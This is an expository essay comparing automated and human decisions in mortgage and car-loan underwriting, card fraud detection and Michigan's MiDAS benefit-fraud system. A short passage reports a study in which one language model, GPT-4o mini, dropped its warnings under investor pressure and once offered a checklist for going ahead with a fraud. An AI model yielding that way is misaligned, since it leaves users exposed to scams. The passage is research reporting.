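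Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that Loan Prospector's rules also led to larger loans at every income level, so the rules could still have caused a broad rise, and that lenders adopted the systems gradually enough for the timing to fit. Their evidence for a local effect in the mid-1990s is fairly strong, but the evidence that the software helped to drive the national boom a decade later is much weaker.

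Freddie Mac's test could not have measured even the local effect. It checked predictions of which of 1,000 borrowers would fall behind, and the results did not depend on how many lenders used the program. Once many lenders used it, their borrowers could bid more for the same houses, and prices rose. A buyer who qualified for a larger loan under the new rules might have to spend part of it on a higher price.

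Shared software also linked distant housing markets. If different lenders in two counties both adopted Loan Prospector, a change in Freddie Mac's rules would reach both counties at once. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that house prices moved more closely together in counties linked this way, although the effect was small for a typical pair. Their estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in this linkage raised the correlation in price growth by about one percentage point in the first years.

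## Car loans: a randomised trial and a reversal in the pandemic

Freddie Mac tested its program only on loans that an underwriter had already approved, so the test couldn't show how the program would handle unscreened applications. A large American car lender did test automated underwriting on unscreened applications. From 2013, it randomly assigned each new application, with even odds, to an automated system or a human underwriter. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, report that the automated loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than the loans underwritten by humans.

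The trial's data end in July 2019. Research on other car lenders suggests that automated underwriting did worse than human underwriting after COVID-19 arrived, though that evidence is much weaker.

### Two ways to price the same loan

Most American car buyers borrow through the dealer, who sends the application to several lenders. Each interested lender bids by offering an interest rate and a price for the loan, and the dealer chooses one of the bids. An underwriter at the lender studied had to decide whether to bid and how low a rate to offer, usually against three to ten competitors. The borrowers were subprime. They paid about 19% interest on average, and nearly a quarter defaulted.

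The human underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers by measures such as credit score and income, with one set of rates for each tier. The automated system entered the risk factors into an equation. According to the online appendix by Jansen and colleagues, the equation's weights came from a regression on default, so it closely resembled the simple formulas that Dawes tested in the 1970s.

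### Why the random draw matters

If automated loans default less often than manual ones in a lender's old records, the software's decisions may not be the reason. The easier applications may have gone to the software, or the lender may have introduced it just as the economy improved. Researchers can adjust only for differences that were recorded.

A random draw gives both sides the same mix of applicants on average, even in traits that nobody recorded. The dealers and borrowers didn't know about the trial, so they couldn't steer applications to one side. Jansen and colleagues also compared loans made in the same month. Any difference in results larger than chance would produce should therefore come from how the two sides handled the applications.

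Random assignment also avoids part of the selective-labels problem. The lender still had no outcomes for rejected applicants, but it could compare the loans made under each method, which is enough to show which method earned more per loan.

The trial randomised about 2 million applications, which led to about 140,000 loans, according to slides that Jansen and colleagues presented in 2021. In a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, Sasha Indarte (2021) pointed out that without data on the rejected applicants, outsiders could not confirm that the two groups started out alike. The groups did produce almost equal numbers of loans, which is reassuring.

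### How large the advantage was

Jansen and colleagues calculated profit by subtracting what the lender paid for a loan from the present value of everything it collected, then dividing by what it paid. Human underwriters' loans earned 26.4%. Automated loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative increase of 10.2%, which is the figure in the headline. The default rate fell from 23.5% to 21.9%, or about 16 fewer defaults per thousand loans.

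The automated loans also carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher. On a typical loan of about $17,800 over 69 months, that adds $4 to $5 to the monthly payment. Borrowers defaulted a little less often but paid more, and the lender gained from both.

About four in ten of the loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers had to estimate their remaining payments. Among the about 19,000 loans whose full term had passed, which needed no estimate, the automated loans were still 2.5 points more profitable.

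In *Human vs. Machine*, a preliminary draft from 2020, Jansen and colleagues found no difference in defaults in the first 12 or 18 months of a loan, but a clear one by 24 months. A manager who checked after a year would have concluded that the software made no difference to defaults.

The advantage also varied by borrower. Automated loans were 4.1 points more profitable in the quarter of loans with the lowest credit scores, and 1.9 points more profitable in the quarter with the highest. For loans that were both low-risk and simple, automated and human decisions performed about equally. So a lender with mostly safe customers can't expect a 10% gain in profit from this kind of software, even if the trial's results are entirely correct.

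### Complex loans and conflicts of interest

Jansen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people struggle with complicated cases. They defined a loan's complexity as the expected size of the error in predicting whether it would default, which they estimated from more than 15 years of the lender's earlier loans. The automated system's lead grew with complexity. Once they controlled for complexity, the lead did not grow with the likelihood of default.

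This fits the older finding that people combine information badly, but the lender's guidelines may also be part of the cause. If a guideline puts two quite different borrowers in the same tier, an underwriter who follows it can't price their loans differently, however well she understands them.

The other explanation is that the underwriters' interests conflicted with the lender's. Indarte reports that the underwriters earned about $41 per contract on average, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. An underwriter could win more contracts by offering lower rates, and the lender bore most of the cost.

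This conflict is visible in how human underwriters responded to one of the lender's rules. To lend a high-risk borrower more than 125% of the car's value, an underwriter needed an exception and had to charge a higher rate. Human-underwritten loans clustered just below that line. The borrowers there were riskier than the human underwriters' other customers, yet they paid lower rates than borrowers with automated loans at the same point. Automated loans just below the line were 7.5 points more profitable, and their three-year default rate was about 8 points lower.

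The two explanations may overlap, since a complicated loan may also be easier to manipulate. Indarte suggested checking whether underwriters bunched complex loans below the line more than simple ones. She also asked whether underwriters would beat the software at maximising their own pay, which would suggest that they had the skill but were using it to earn more.

### A reason to remove discretion even without better predictions

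Suppose an underwriter correctly expects a loan to lose the lender $100 on average. She still earns her $41 if she wins the contract, so she may take the loan unless she expects it to cut her quarterly pay by more than that. Software with the same forecast would turn the loan down. The lender would therefore gain by replacing her with the software, even though it predicted no better.

Management therefore had a reason to automate other than accuracy. It could also have changed how it paid its staff, or replaced the sharp 125% line with a gradual increase in price. The trial compared software with people working under this commission scheme and these guidelines, so it can't show how salaried underwriters with better guidelines would have done.

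The reason for automating also affects how much freedom staff should keep. A lender that wants better forecasts can let underwriters override the software when they have information it lacks. If the lender wants to stop underwriters from chasing commissions, overrides would let them continue, so automatic execution looks more attractive. Indarte makes a related point about competition, arguing that software that managers can't override commits a lender to its prices.

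According to the 2020 draft, the lender sent more applications to the software near the end of the period, as management grew more confident in it. Other car lenders have gone further. Tom Anderson, chief executive of Exeter Finance, argues in WardsAuto's *Human Touch Can Smudge Lending Decisions, Says Exeter Finance CEO* that automated systems are hard to beat once people set them up properly. His company's system could decide on a loan in 20 seconds.

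### Testing the advantage in the pandemic

Many car lenders still employ underwriters despite the apparent success of automation. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) suggests that people serve as a safeguard when conditions change suddenly. Khoei used data that American issuers of securities backed by car loans must publish, which show whether software or a person underwrote each loan. Capital One and Ford Credit relied almost entirely on software, while Nissan's finance arm underwrote more than half of its loans by hand.

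Comparing manually approved loans directly with automatically approved ones would be unfair, because the manual ones come from the doubtful applications. Software usually screens applications first, approves the clearly good ones, rejects the clearly bad ones and refers the rest to an analyst.

Khoei instead looked for credit scores where the chance of automated underwriting jumped. At Nissan it rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. At Volkswagen's finance arm it rose by 20 points at 660 and by 24 points at 700. A Nissan borrower with a score of 721 is almost the same as one with 719, but is more likely to get an automated decision. Khoei therefore compared loans on either side of each cut-off, before and after the pandemic began.

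Her paper is unpublished, and two versions from 2025 differ on important points. In the July version of *When Models Fail*, automated underwriting had an advantage before the pandemic and then lost it, but in the September version it had no clear advantage before the pandemic.

| | July version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Loans near the cut-offs | 13,924 | 179,968 |
| When lenders made them | January 2019 to September 2020 | January 2018 to December 2022 |
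| Before the pandemic | Automated loans defaulted less | No significant difference |
| Change in automated loans' three-year default rate, relative to manual loans | About 6.3 points worse | 14.3 points worse |
| Loan terms after the pandemic began | No significant change | Automated loans larger relative to the car's value |

Khoei reconciles the September result with the randomised trial by noting that her cut-offs are at fairly high credit scores, where the trial also showed little difference. In both versions, automated loans got worse relative to manual ones once the pandemic began.

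### Why a model might fail in a shock

To see how the proposed mechanism works, suppose a hotel worker applied for a car loan in May 2020 with a credit score of 720. A model would have estimated her risk from the default rate of earlier borrowers with similar files, but most of them had never faced the closure of their whole industry. Her score might also have understated her risk, because relief programmes let people postpone payments without damaging their credit records. Mortgage models had failed before 2008 partly because lenders changed how they checked borrowers, whereas in 2020 the borrowers' circumstances changed.

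An analyst who read the news could ask for a larger down payment or approve a smaller loan, but the lender needed new repayment records to refit the model, and these arrive slowly. In the randomised trial, a real difference in defaults took nearly two years to appear. Khoei's September version finds that the gap between automated and manual loans later narrowed, which she takes as a sign that lenders had updated their models.

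### How far to trust the reversal

The estimate of 14.3 points is too large to take at face value. Software had underwritten about a third of the loans near the cut-offs, and only 2.7% of all the loans near the cut-offs defaulted within three years. Even if every default had been on an automated loan, only about 8% of automated loans would have defaulted.

Part of the explanation lies in the method. Crossing a cut-off changes how the lender handles only some of the loans, so the method divides the change in defaults by the change in automation. In the September version the relevant change in automation is 5.6 points. An effect of 14.3 points therefore corresponds to a shift in defaults of only about 0.8 points between the two sides of the cut-offs:

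0.8 ÷ 0.056 ≈ 14.3

A general fall in defaults could have produced a shift of that size. Before the pandemic, 3.5% of loans above the cut-offs and 4.8% of those below them defaulted within three years, a gap of 1.3 points. Khoei's summary figures imply that about 2% of the earlier loans defaulted within two years, compared with well under 1% of the later ones. As default rates fell on both sides of the cut-offs, the gap between them would have shrunk whoever had underwritten the loans. Khoei adjusts for credit score in the same way in both periods, so the smaller gap could wrongly appear in her results as a decline in automated underwriting.

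She also compares whole lenders and finds that three-year default rates at fully automated lenders rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to lenders that used both methods, with the worst results among borrowers with low scores. The comparison covers more than 4 million loans and allows for changes in default among borrowers with similar scores and incomes. However, the two groups of lenders had very different customers. Before the pandemic, 2.2% of loans at the fully automated lenders defaulted within three years, compared with 8.3% at the others, so relief payments may have helped customers of the other lenders more.

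The mechanism is still plausible, and the trial's data end before the pandemic. A lender that automated because of the trial could not assume that the advantage would last through a shock. But Khoei's estimates don't yet show how much of the advantage disappeared, or even that automated underwriting became worse than human underwriting.

### When a little discretion helps

A lender can combine automation and discretion by letting staff adjust the model's output. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested this with 428 trade creditors, companies that supply goods to other businesses and let them pay later. All subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose model scored their customers and recommended a credit limit for each. The researchers randomly gave about half of the creditors an on-screen slider that let them raise or lower the limit, and told them to use it if they had private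 information.

Creditors with the slider moved further from the model's recommendations, and their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the control group's customers. The improvement in credit risk came entirely from very opaque customers, meaning private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. For other firms, the extra discretion made no measurable difference.

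The suppliers and the car underwriters knew different things, which could explain why this seems to contradict the car-loan trial, where people did worst on the hardest cases. A supplier may have dealt with a customer for years and seen its orders shrink, whereas a car underwriter mostly sees a stranger's application. A case can be hard because the file holds many facts that are difficult to combine, which favours a model, or because important facts are missing from it, which favours someone who knows them.

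Incentives mattered here too. When several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but won more orders. This may have been sensible, because suppliers profit from sales as well as prompt payment, and the model predicted only payment. The experiment ran for only about three months after the slider appeared, so it can't show whether the extra sales were worth the risk. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

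Newer studies have similar findings. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that loan officers at a lender to small businesses added more profit to an AI model's recommendations when they used more information from outside the standard data, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's. According to slides for *The value of Man in AI and Man*, the lender, in Zhejiang, China, let AI decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought its loan officers back. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's advice.

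### How many loans to leave to people

None of these studies estimates what share of loans a lender should keep under human underwriting to protect against a shock. The following example, which uses only illustrative figures, shows what that share depends on.

Suppose a lender makes 10,000 loans a year. In a normal year, an automated loan earns $100 more than a manual one. In a shock year it earns $400 less, and one year in ten brings a shock. The average advantage of automation is then

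0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $400 = $50 per loan

A lender that cares only about average profit would automate everything. Keeping 1,000 loans manual would cost it $100,000 in a normal year and save it $400,000 in a shock year, for an average loss of $50,000 a year.

The result changes if the underwriters can take on more work in an emergency. If the same team could handle 3,000 loans in a shock year, it would save $1.2 million:

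0.1 × $1,200,000 − 0.9 × $100,000 = $30,000 a year

The team pays for itself once it can handle more than 2,250 loans in a shock year. Real lenders may not manage that. Khoei estimates that the automated share fell by only 2.6 percentage points after the pandemic began, because underwriters had little spare time and new ones take a long time to train. In the example, a shift of that size would raise the team's load from 1,000 loans to 1,260, and the lender would still lose about $40,000 a year on average. It might accept that cost if a very bad year could bankrupt it, but the team would give it little protection, since 1,260 manual loans would prevent only an eighth of the $4 million shortfall.

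If the lender chooses its manual loans at random, it can also use them to check whether its model still has an advantage. With default rates like those in the trial, comparing 1,000 manual loans with 9,000 automated ones would usually reveal a gap of four percentage points but would probably miss one as small as the trial's 1.6 points. The lender would also have to wait to see which borrowers default.

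It is harder to choose which loans to leave to people. In the trial, human underwriters did about as well as the software on safe, simple loans, so giving them those loans would cost the lender little. But underwriters who saw only safe borrowers would get no practice with risky ones, and Khoei finds the largest losses in the pandemic among borrowers with low credit scores. The software also had its largest lead on those loans in normal years, so letting underwriters practise on them would cost the lender the most.

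## Card payment fraud: scores that block payments before anyone sees them

A bank that issues payment cards has a fraction of a second to approve or decline a payment, so it can't choose how many payments to leave to employees, as a car lender can with applications and its underwriters. Software scores each payment and approves or declines it by comparing the score with a threshold. An employee may look at the case later. The main human decision is where to set the threshold, which the bank does once for millions of payments.

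### One payment from start to finish

Suppose a woman orders $90 headphones online. The shop's payment company sends a request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued her card. The network can add a fraud score on the way. Mastercard (2024) says its scoring service helps banks with 143 billion payments a year, and that a newer version takes less than 50 milliseconds. Visa says in CNA's *Using AI to stay ahead of payment fraud*, an advertising feature, that it handles more than 250 billion payments a year, with about 500 data points for each.

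The bank's software then combines the score with what the bank knows about her account. If the result is above the threshold, the shop's website shows her that the payment has failed. She can phone the bank, try another card or give up. In the terms used for loans, this is automatic execution. Any override comes afterwards, usually only if the customer complains.

The shop may run its own model, and it has more time to decide because it can hold an order before shipping it. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a large online retailer whose model scores each order from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves the 82.1% of orders that score below 500 and rejects the 3.2% that score above 617.

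An analyst reviews the orders in between, along with a few flagged by other rules. She sees the addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's device and the card's history. She can approve the order, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer. So people decide some cases, mostly those that were hardest for the model to classify.

### Too many payments, too little time

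Spread evenly over a year, 143 billion payments come to about 4,500 a second. Fraud analysts in an experiment described below took about 45 seconds per order when they could see a model's score. At that pace, reviewing every payment would take about 900,000 full-time analysts, and every customer would have to wait for a review. The problem already existed in 2002, when the statisticians Bolton and Hand noted that Barclaycard alone carried about 350 million transactions a year in the United Kingdom, or 11 a second.

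Banks have a reason to automate fraud checks even if analysts are much better than software at recognising fraud, because payments are too fast and too numerous for a person to check each one. In a 2026 survey in PYMNTS's *Nearly 9 in 10 Card Issuers Turn to AI to Stop Fraud*, 89% of card issuers planned to adopt or expand at least one AI tool against fraud, and 63% planned to use real-time detection. Help Net Security's *The new economics of fraud* (2026) summarises a report by Visa, which sells automated fraud detection, warning that faster attacks put pressure on firms that rely on manual review. The law can also leave more room for automation in fraud detection than in other uses. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classes credit scoring as high-risk but exempts fraud detection from that category.

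This is also why new fraud models are usually compared with older rules or models. Freddie Mac and the car lender could compare software with underwriters already doing the job, but no bank has a record of staff approving each card payment as it arrives.

### From fixed rules to neural networks

One of the first large trials took place at Mellon Bank, which had 1.6 million credit card accounts. Its old system used fixed rules, such as flagging any account with more than four transactions in a day. A holiday or a morning of Christmas shopping could easily trigger that rule.

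In 1993 the bank installed a neural network from a company called Nestor. A neural network is a statistical model that adjusts many internal weights until its output fits past examples, here of normal and fraudulent account activity. American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud* gives the bank's results after seven months:

| | Fixed rules | Neural network |
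|---|---|---|
| Flags per day | Up to 1,000 | About 400 |
| Calls to cardholders per day | About 150 | About 120 |
| Frauds found | One a week | Four a day |

The bank described this as 28 times the previous rate. About one call in 30 uncovered a fraud under the network, compared with about one in 1,050 under the old rules, though most calls still found none. The network also helped cut the time an account stayed blocked before the bank assigned it to an investigator, from 11 days to two.

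These figures come from one customer's before-and-after comparison, and fraud itself may have changed over the period. That probably doesn't explain all of such a large improvement, and fixed rules as crude as Mellon's were easy to beat. *Credit Card Fraud Detection with a Neural-Network*, a 1994 study of the technique by Nestor's Doug Reilly and his colleague Sushmito Ghosh, also used rules as the baseline. The trial made a good case for replacing the rules, but it couldn't show whether the network recognised fraud better than an investigator looking at the same account.

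### A 99.5% accurate model that mostly blocks honest customers

Fraud is rare, but estimates of its rate depend on what one counts. *Neural Data Mining for Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Brause, Langsdorf and Hepp, puts it at about one card transaction in a thousand. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) reports about one card payment in ten thousand in Cyprus in 2024. A Visa executive quoted in PYMNTS's *Visa Extends Risk Management Solutions to Non-Visa Transactions* put fraud by value at about 7 cents per $100 on Visa's network.

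The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) reports a much lower figure, about 0.002% of value, but it covers all types of payment, including bank transfers, which are often much larger. Published rates also tend to reflect fraud that got through, so the share of fraud among the attempted payments a model scores should be higher.

Take one million attempted payments and a base rate of one in a thousand, so that 1,000 are fraudulent and 999,000 are honest. Suppose the model detects 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest payments, and that the bank declines everything it flags:

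frauds blocked: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900

honest payments blocked: 0.005 × 999,000 = 4,995

precision: 900 ÷ (900 + 4,995) = 15%

The model classifies 99.5% of payments correctly and catches nine in ten frauds, yet it blocks more than five honest payments for every fraudulent one. At the Cypriot fraud rate of one in ten thousand payments, the same model would block 90 frauds and about 5,000 honest payments in every million, so fewer than 2% of the payments it blocked would be fraudulent.

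Approving every payment would catch no fraud but would be correct 99.9% of the time, so Brause and colleagues considered any lower accuracy unacceptable.

### Choosing the threshold

If the bank raises the threshold, it blocks fewer honest customers but misses more fraud. The table continues the example with invented but plausible figures for one model at three thresholds.

| Decline payments scoring above | Frauds blocked, of 1,000 | Honest payments blocked, of 999,000 | Precision |
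|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 850 | 700 | 999 | 41% |
| 950 | 400 | 100 | 80% |

Suppose each missed fraud costs the bank $150 and each wrongly declined payment costs it $5 in lost fees and phone calls. The total cost is then about $40,000 at the lowest threshold, $50,000 at the middle one and $90,500 at the highest. The lowest threshold is best for the bank, even though it blocks five honest customers for every fraudster. At these costs, declining a payment saves money on average whenever the chance of fraud is above about 3%, because at that point the expected loss from approving it (3% of $150) roughly equals the expected cost of declining it (97% of $5).

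The best threshold changes if the costs to the shop and the customer are included. If a wrong decline costs the bank, the shop and the customer $30 between them, the totals become about $165,000, $75,000 and $93,000, and the middle threshold is best. Lowering the threshold from 850 to 700 stops another 200 frauds but blocks another 3,996 honest payments, about 20 for each extra fraud stopped.

### Who pays for each mistake

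When a stolen card is used for fraud, the bank or the shop usually bears the loss. The consumer group Which? says victims in Britain almost always get their money back. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, counted 3.2 million cases of fraudulent remote purchases in 2025, with losses of £423.5 million, or about £130 a case.

When an online retailer approves a fraudulent order, it has to refund the real cardholder, loses the goods and pays a surcharge to the card processor. Amarasinghe and colleagues add that a retailer with lax checks attracts more fraud and can face penalties. They put the full cost at three times the order's value.

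A wrong decline costs the retailer less. The researchers assumed a 50% chance that it loses the sale and a 10% chance that it loses the customer's future business, which they valued at three times the order. The expected cost is then 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 of the order's value. Writing *p* for the chance of fraud, the retailer breaks even on a decline when

p × 3 = (1 − p) × 0.8

which gives p ≈ 21%. On these assumptions it should decline an order that has a 25% chance of being fraudulent, although three such customers in four are honest. The calculation counts an honest customer's trouble only if she takes her money elsewhere. If she loses a train seat because her card failed but keeps using the card, the loss appears nowhere in the accounts.

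Companies know that wrong declines are costly. John Munn, Visa's head of predictive fraud intelligence, argues in PYMNTS's *How Visa Helps Businesses Stay Ahead of Payment Fraud* that fraud teams can't judge success only by how much bad activity they stop, because broad controls also block good customers. He doesn't say how often that happens.

### Company claims and missing outcomes

Mastercard says its newer system raised fraud detection by 20% on average in initial modelling and cut false positives by more than 85% in the company's own analysis. If the model in the example cut false positives by 85% while still detecting 90% of fraud, wrong declines would fall from 4,995 to about 750 and precision would rise from 15% to about 55%.

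But the announcement gives neither the starting rates nor the thresholds. In the table above, a bank can cut false positives by 80% without improving the model, by moving the threshold from 700 to 850, though it would also catch fewer frauds. To show that a new model is better, a company has to report both rates at the same setting, or show that one improved while the other stayed the same.

Outsiders can rarely check the results that sellers of fraud detection systems report. Bolton and Hand pointed out that describing a detection method in detail would help criminals evade it, and that companies withhold data and often censor results. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but it means readers have to rely on the seller's own calculations.

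Figures for blocked fraud are even harder to interpret. Visa (2025) announced in a headline that it had stopped 144% more "fraud attempts" over the Black Friday weekend than a year earlier, but the text below called them "suspected" fraudulent activity. A declined payment never produces a disputed charge, so the bank lacks part of the evidence about whether it was fraudulent, just as a lender can't see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The bank does have more evidence than the lender, because some honest customers will phone to complain or approve the payment on a second try. Unless the bank removes those cases from the count, lowering the score at which it blocks payments will add honest payments to the total of fraud stopped.

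### What happens when analysts see the score

Feedzai, a Portuguese company that makes fraud-detection software, tested how a score affects the people who judge payments in the review band. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked three professional fraud analysts to approve or decline the online retailer's past orders, whose outcomes were known. The analysts first saw only the order data, then the data with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation.

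Each explanation listed the six features that had moved the score most, showing those that raised it in red and those that lowered it in green. The researchers tried three standard methods of generating these explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with the same three analysts but a more realistic design.

| What the analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: time per order | 2022: accuracy | 2022: time per order |
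|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s |
| Data, score and explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 43.0–50.3 s | 80.9–83.2% | 57.7–67.3 s |

In a 2021 test, seeing the model's score made analysts a quarter faster but reduced their accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing, since half of the orders in the sample were fraudulent. Adding explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but that difference could have been due to chance. Jesus and colleagues suggest that the score was unhelpful because the test included only orders the model was unsure about.

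The second experiment used the true share of fraud in the review band, about 15%, and let analysts escalate an order as they would at work. Each condition had 500 orders, up from 200 or 300 before. This time the score improved accuracy by almost six percentage points. Adding explanations made reviews take longer without improving accuracy further.

The different shares of fraud alone don't explain the reversal. If the analysts in 2021 had caught frauds and flagged honest orders at the same rates in a sample with 15% fraud, they would still have done worse with the score, at about 72% compared with 77% without it. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the unusual mix may have changed how the analysts judged the orders, since people who expect one fraud in seven may be confused by one in two. Chance could also explain the reversal, given three analysts and 200 orders per condition. In both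 experiments the analysts worked without the score first and with it later, so practice could explain some of the gain in speed. The later result deserves more weight, but neither settles how scores affect fraud analysts in general.

Accuracy is also a misleading measure here, because with 15% fraud, an analyst who approved every order would have been right 85% of the time, which beats every condition in the table. The researchers therefore also calculated how much potential revenue the mistakes lost. The loss was 9.5% with data alone and 8.9% with the score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If all orders were the same size, approving everything would have lost about 13%, so the analysts lost less revenue despite being less accurate.

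The score mainly reduced how often analysts declined honest customers. Their false-positive rate fell from 18.7% to 12%, while they caught about 49% of the frauds with or without it. Precision rose from 31% to 42%, so most of the orders they declined were still honest, but declining pays for this retailer once precision exceeds 21%.

They also escalated less, sending 2.2% of orders to a senior colleague, down from 5.9%. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted 600 seconds for each escalation. If the average times include those seconds, as the researchers' discussion implies, about 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from escalating less often. But the researchers assumed that senior analysts always get the answer right, so fewer escalations also means fewer of the most reliable decisions.

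The standard explanations made analysts more confident but no more accurate. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27% to 36% with these explanations. When the researchers substituted explanations made of randomly chosen features, accuracy was 82.7%, about the same as with real ones, although analysts noticed that something was wrong and reported less confidence. Analysts would have told a manager that explanations helped, but that answer would not have shown whether their decisions improved. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) warns of a similar reliance on risk scores among officials who look for fraud in public programmes.

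Neither experiment measured how well the model would perform without the analysts, which a bank would need to know before removing people from the review band.

### Fraud that the customer approves

A payment score is good at detecting when someone other than the cardholder may be paying. It is less useful when a criminal has persuaded the cardholder to pay, because the device, location and password are all the cardholder's. Visa considers checks at authorisation to be of limited use against such scams, according to Help Net Security. The EBA finds that this kind of manipulation is increasing in Europe, while strong customer authentication still works against the frauds it was designed to stop.

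A warning before the customer decides might help more than a block afterwards. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) tested whether language models, the technology behind chatbots, give such warnings to would-be investors. He gave seven models 12 written investment scenarios. Three involved ordinary regulated funds, three involved risky but legal investments, and six involved frauds, such as a fund promising 40% a year with no volatility. Some investors asked a neutral question, others were already keen to invest, and all pressed the model again in later messages. The test produced 3,360 conversations.

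For comparison, he recruited 1,201 American adults online in April 2026 to play the adviser, each in one scenario. Before any pressure, they recommended the frauds 13% to 14% of the time, while the models never did. After giving a first warning, 16% to 26% of people dropped it when the investor pushed back, depending on the type of fraud and how the investor had opened. The models did so 0% to 8% of the time.

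The human advisers were members of the public. Most did well on a test of financial literacy, but they didn't have to be professionals, so the study doesn't show how the models compare with licensed advisers. It is still relevant to someone who would otherwise ask a friend.

The gap between people and models in resisting pressure is also less certain than the gap in their first answers. People reported whether they were still warning the investor, while another language model, GPT-4o, classified the models' replies. When GPT-4o also classified the people's written answers, only 4% to 12% of people dropped their warning to a keen investor. That calculation excluded 29% of the participants who reached this stage, because their second answers were off-topic, were too short or contained no assessment.

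The models behind this average also differed. Under pressure, GPT-4o mini weakened its initially strong warnings by 2.3 points on a five-point scale, and in one case it dropped its warning and offered a checklist for going ahead. The versions of Claude and Gemini in the test strengthened their warnings slightly.

The models also recommended good investments less often than people did, choosing the ordinary funds 44% of the time compared with 78% for people. They almost never warned against these funds, so the problem was withheld recommendations more than false alarms. Even so, advice that leaves out index funds is of limited use to savers.

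A scenario study like this can show how advisers respond to the same words under controlled conditions, but not how a system would perform in a bank. Half of the scenarios were frauds, which Powdthavee wrote to match types that regulators had already described. Real schemes are more ambiguous and make up a far smaller share of what people ask about, so false warnings could outnumber true ones even if the false-warning rate were low. The test also involved no real losses, and it didn't measure whether investors who were warned kept their money.

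### When software closes the alert

A bank could also automate the last step by letting an AI agent, a program that can look up records and act on them, close fraud or money-laundering alerts without an analyst. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 55% of financial firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but firms described only 2% as fully autonomous.

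That 2% is a share of uses, so it is a poor guide to the share of decisions. A legal team's drafting assistant and a model that scores every card payment each count as one use, though the model may act millions of times a day. Software alone could therefore be making most individual decisions in the financial system without contradicting the survey.

Mistakes are harder to find when software closes money-laundering alerts than when it screens card payments. If it wrongly declines a payment, the customer may complain, and if it wrongly approves one, the cardholder will probably dispute the charge. But if it wrongly closes an alert, the launderer has no reason to tell anyone. To find these mistakes, the bank would have to have analysts review a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the software's conclusions.

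Even that takes a lot of work when true cases are rare. Suppose an agent closes 10,000 alerts a month and wrongly closes 1% of them. A random check of 500 would turn up about five mistakes on average, but could easily turn up anywhere from one to ten. A bank that found two mistakes one month and eight the next couldn't tell whether the agent had got worse.

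## Benefit fraud in Michigan and the Netherlands: flags treated as findings

A state that wrongly suspects someone of benefit fraud can stop her income, demand back what it has already paid and add a penalty, whereas a bank customer whose honest card payment is blocked usually finds out at once and can pay another way. In 2013 Michigan began using software to find fraud in unemployment claims, and the Netherlands began using a model to select which childcare and rent benefit claims staff should check. Both governments relied on their software for years, though neither is known to have tested whether its software was more accurate than its staff at judging claims.

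### Michigan: from a mismatch to a debt

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. MiDAS's designers meant it to run without human oversight, according to Bridge Michigan. Until August 2015, it could take a claim from first suspicion to a formal finding of fraud without an employee reading the file.

Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses his job and claims benefits for the other eight. His employer reports only his total wages for the quarter. Claimants' lawyers said that MiDAS could spread that total evenly over all 13 weeks, so he would appear to have earned $500 in each week for which he truthfully reported nothing. His reports would not match the software's weekly figures, and the software would open a fraud case.

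MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether he had intentionally given false information. He had ten days to reply. Many people had stopped drawing benefits by then and had no reason to check the online account where the questionnaire arrived. If a claimant didn't answer, or the software classed his answer as unsatisfactory, MiDAS issued a finding of intentional misrepresentation.

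State law at the time allowed a penalty of up to four times the benefits involved, plus interest. On $2,000 of benefits, the man could owe $10,000. He had 30 days to appeal, after which the agency could take the money from his wages and tax refunds. FOX 17 (2016) reported that the agency had fined innocent people tens of thousands of dollars, and that a state audit had found it needed to explain better why it was accusing them.

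A mismatch shows that two records disagree, and the software may have detected such disagreements very reliably. But fraud also requires that the claimant meant to deceive, and wage records contain almost no evidence of that. MiDAS instead treated a claimant's failure to answer a questionnaire as an admission of fraud.

### How many findings were wrong

In December 2016, Michigan Public (2016) reported on a state review of fraud findings that MiDAS had made by itself. 93% of the findings were wrong, and Associated Press (2017) confirmed that this figure applied to cases the computer system had decided. The review covered about 22,000 findings, too many for chance to explain the error rate.

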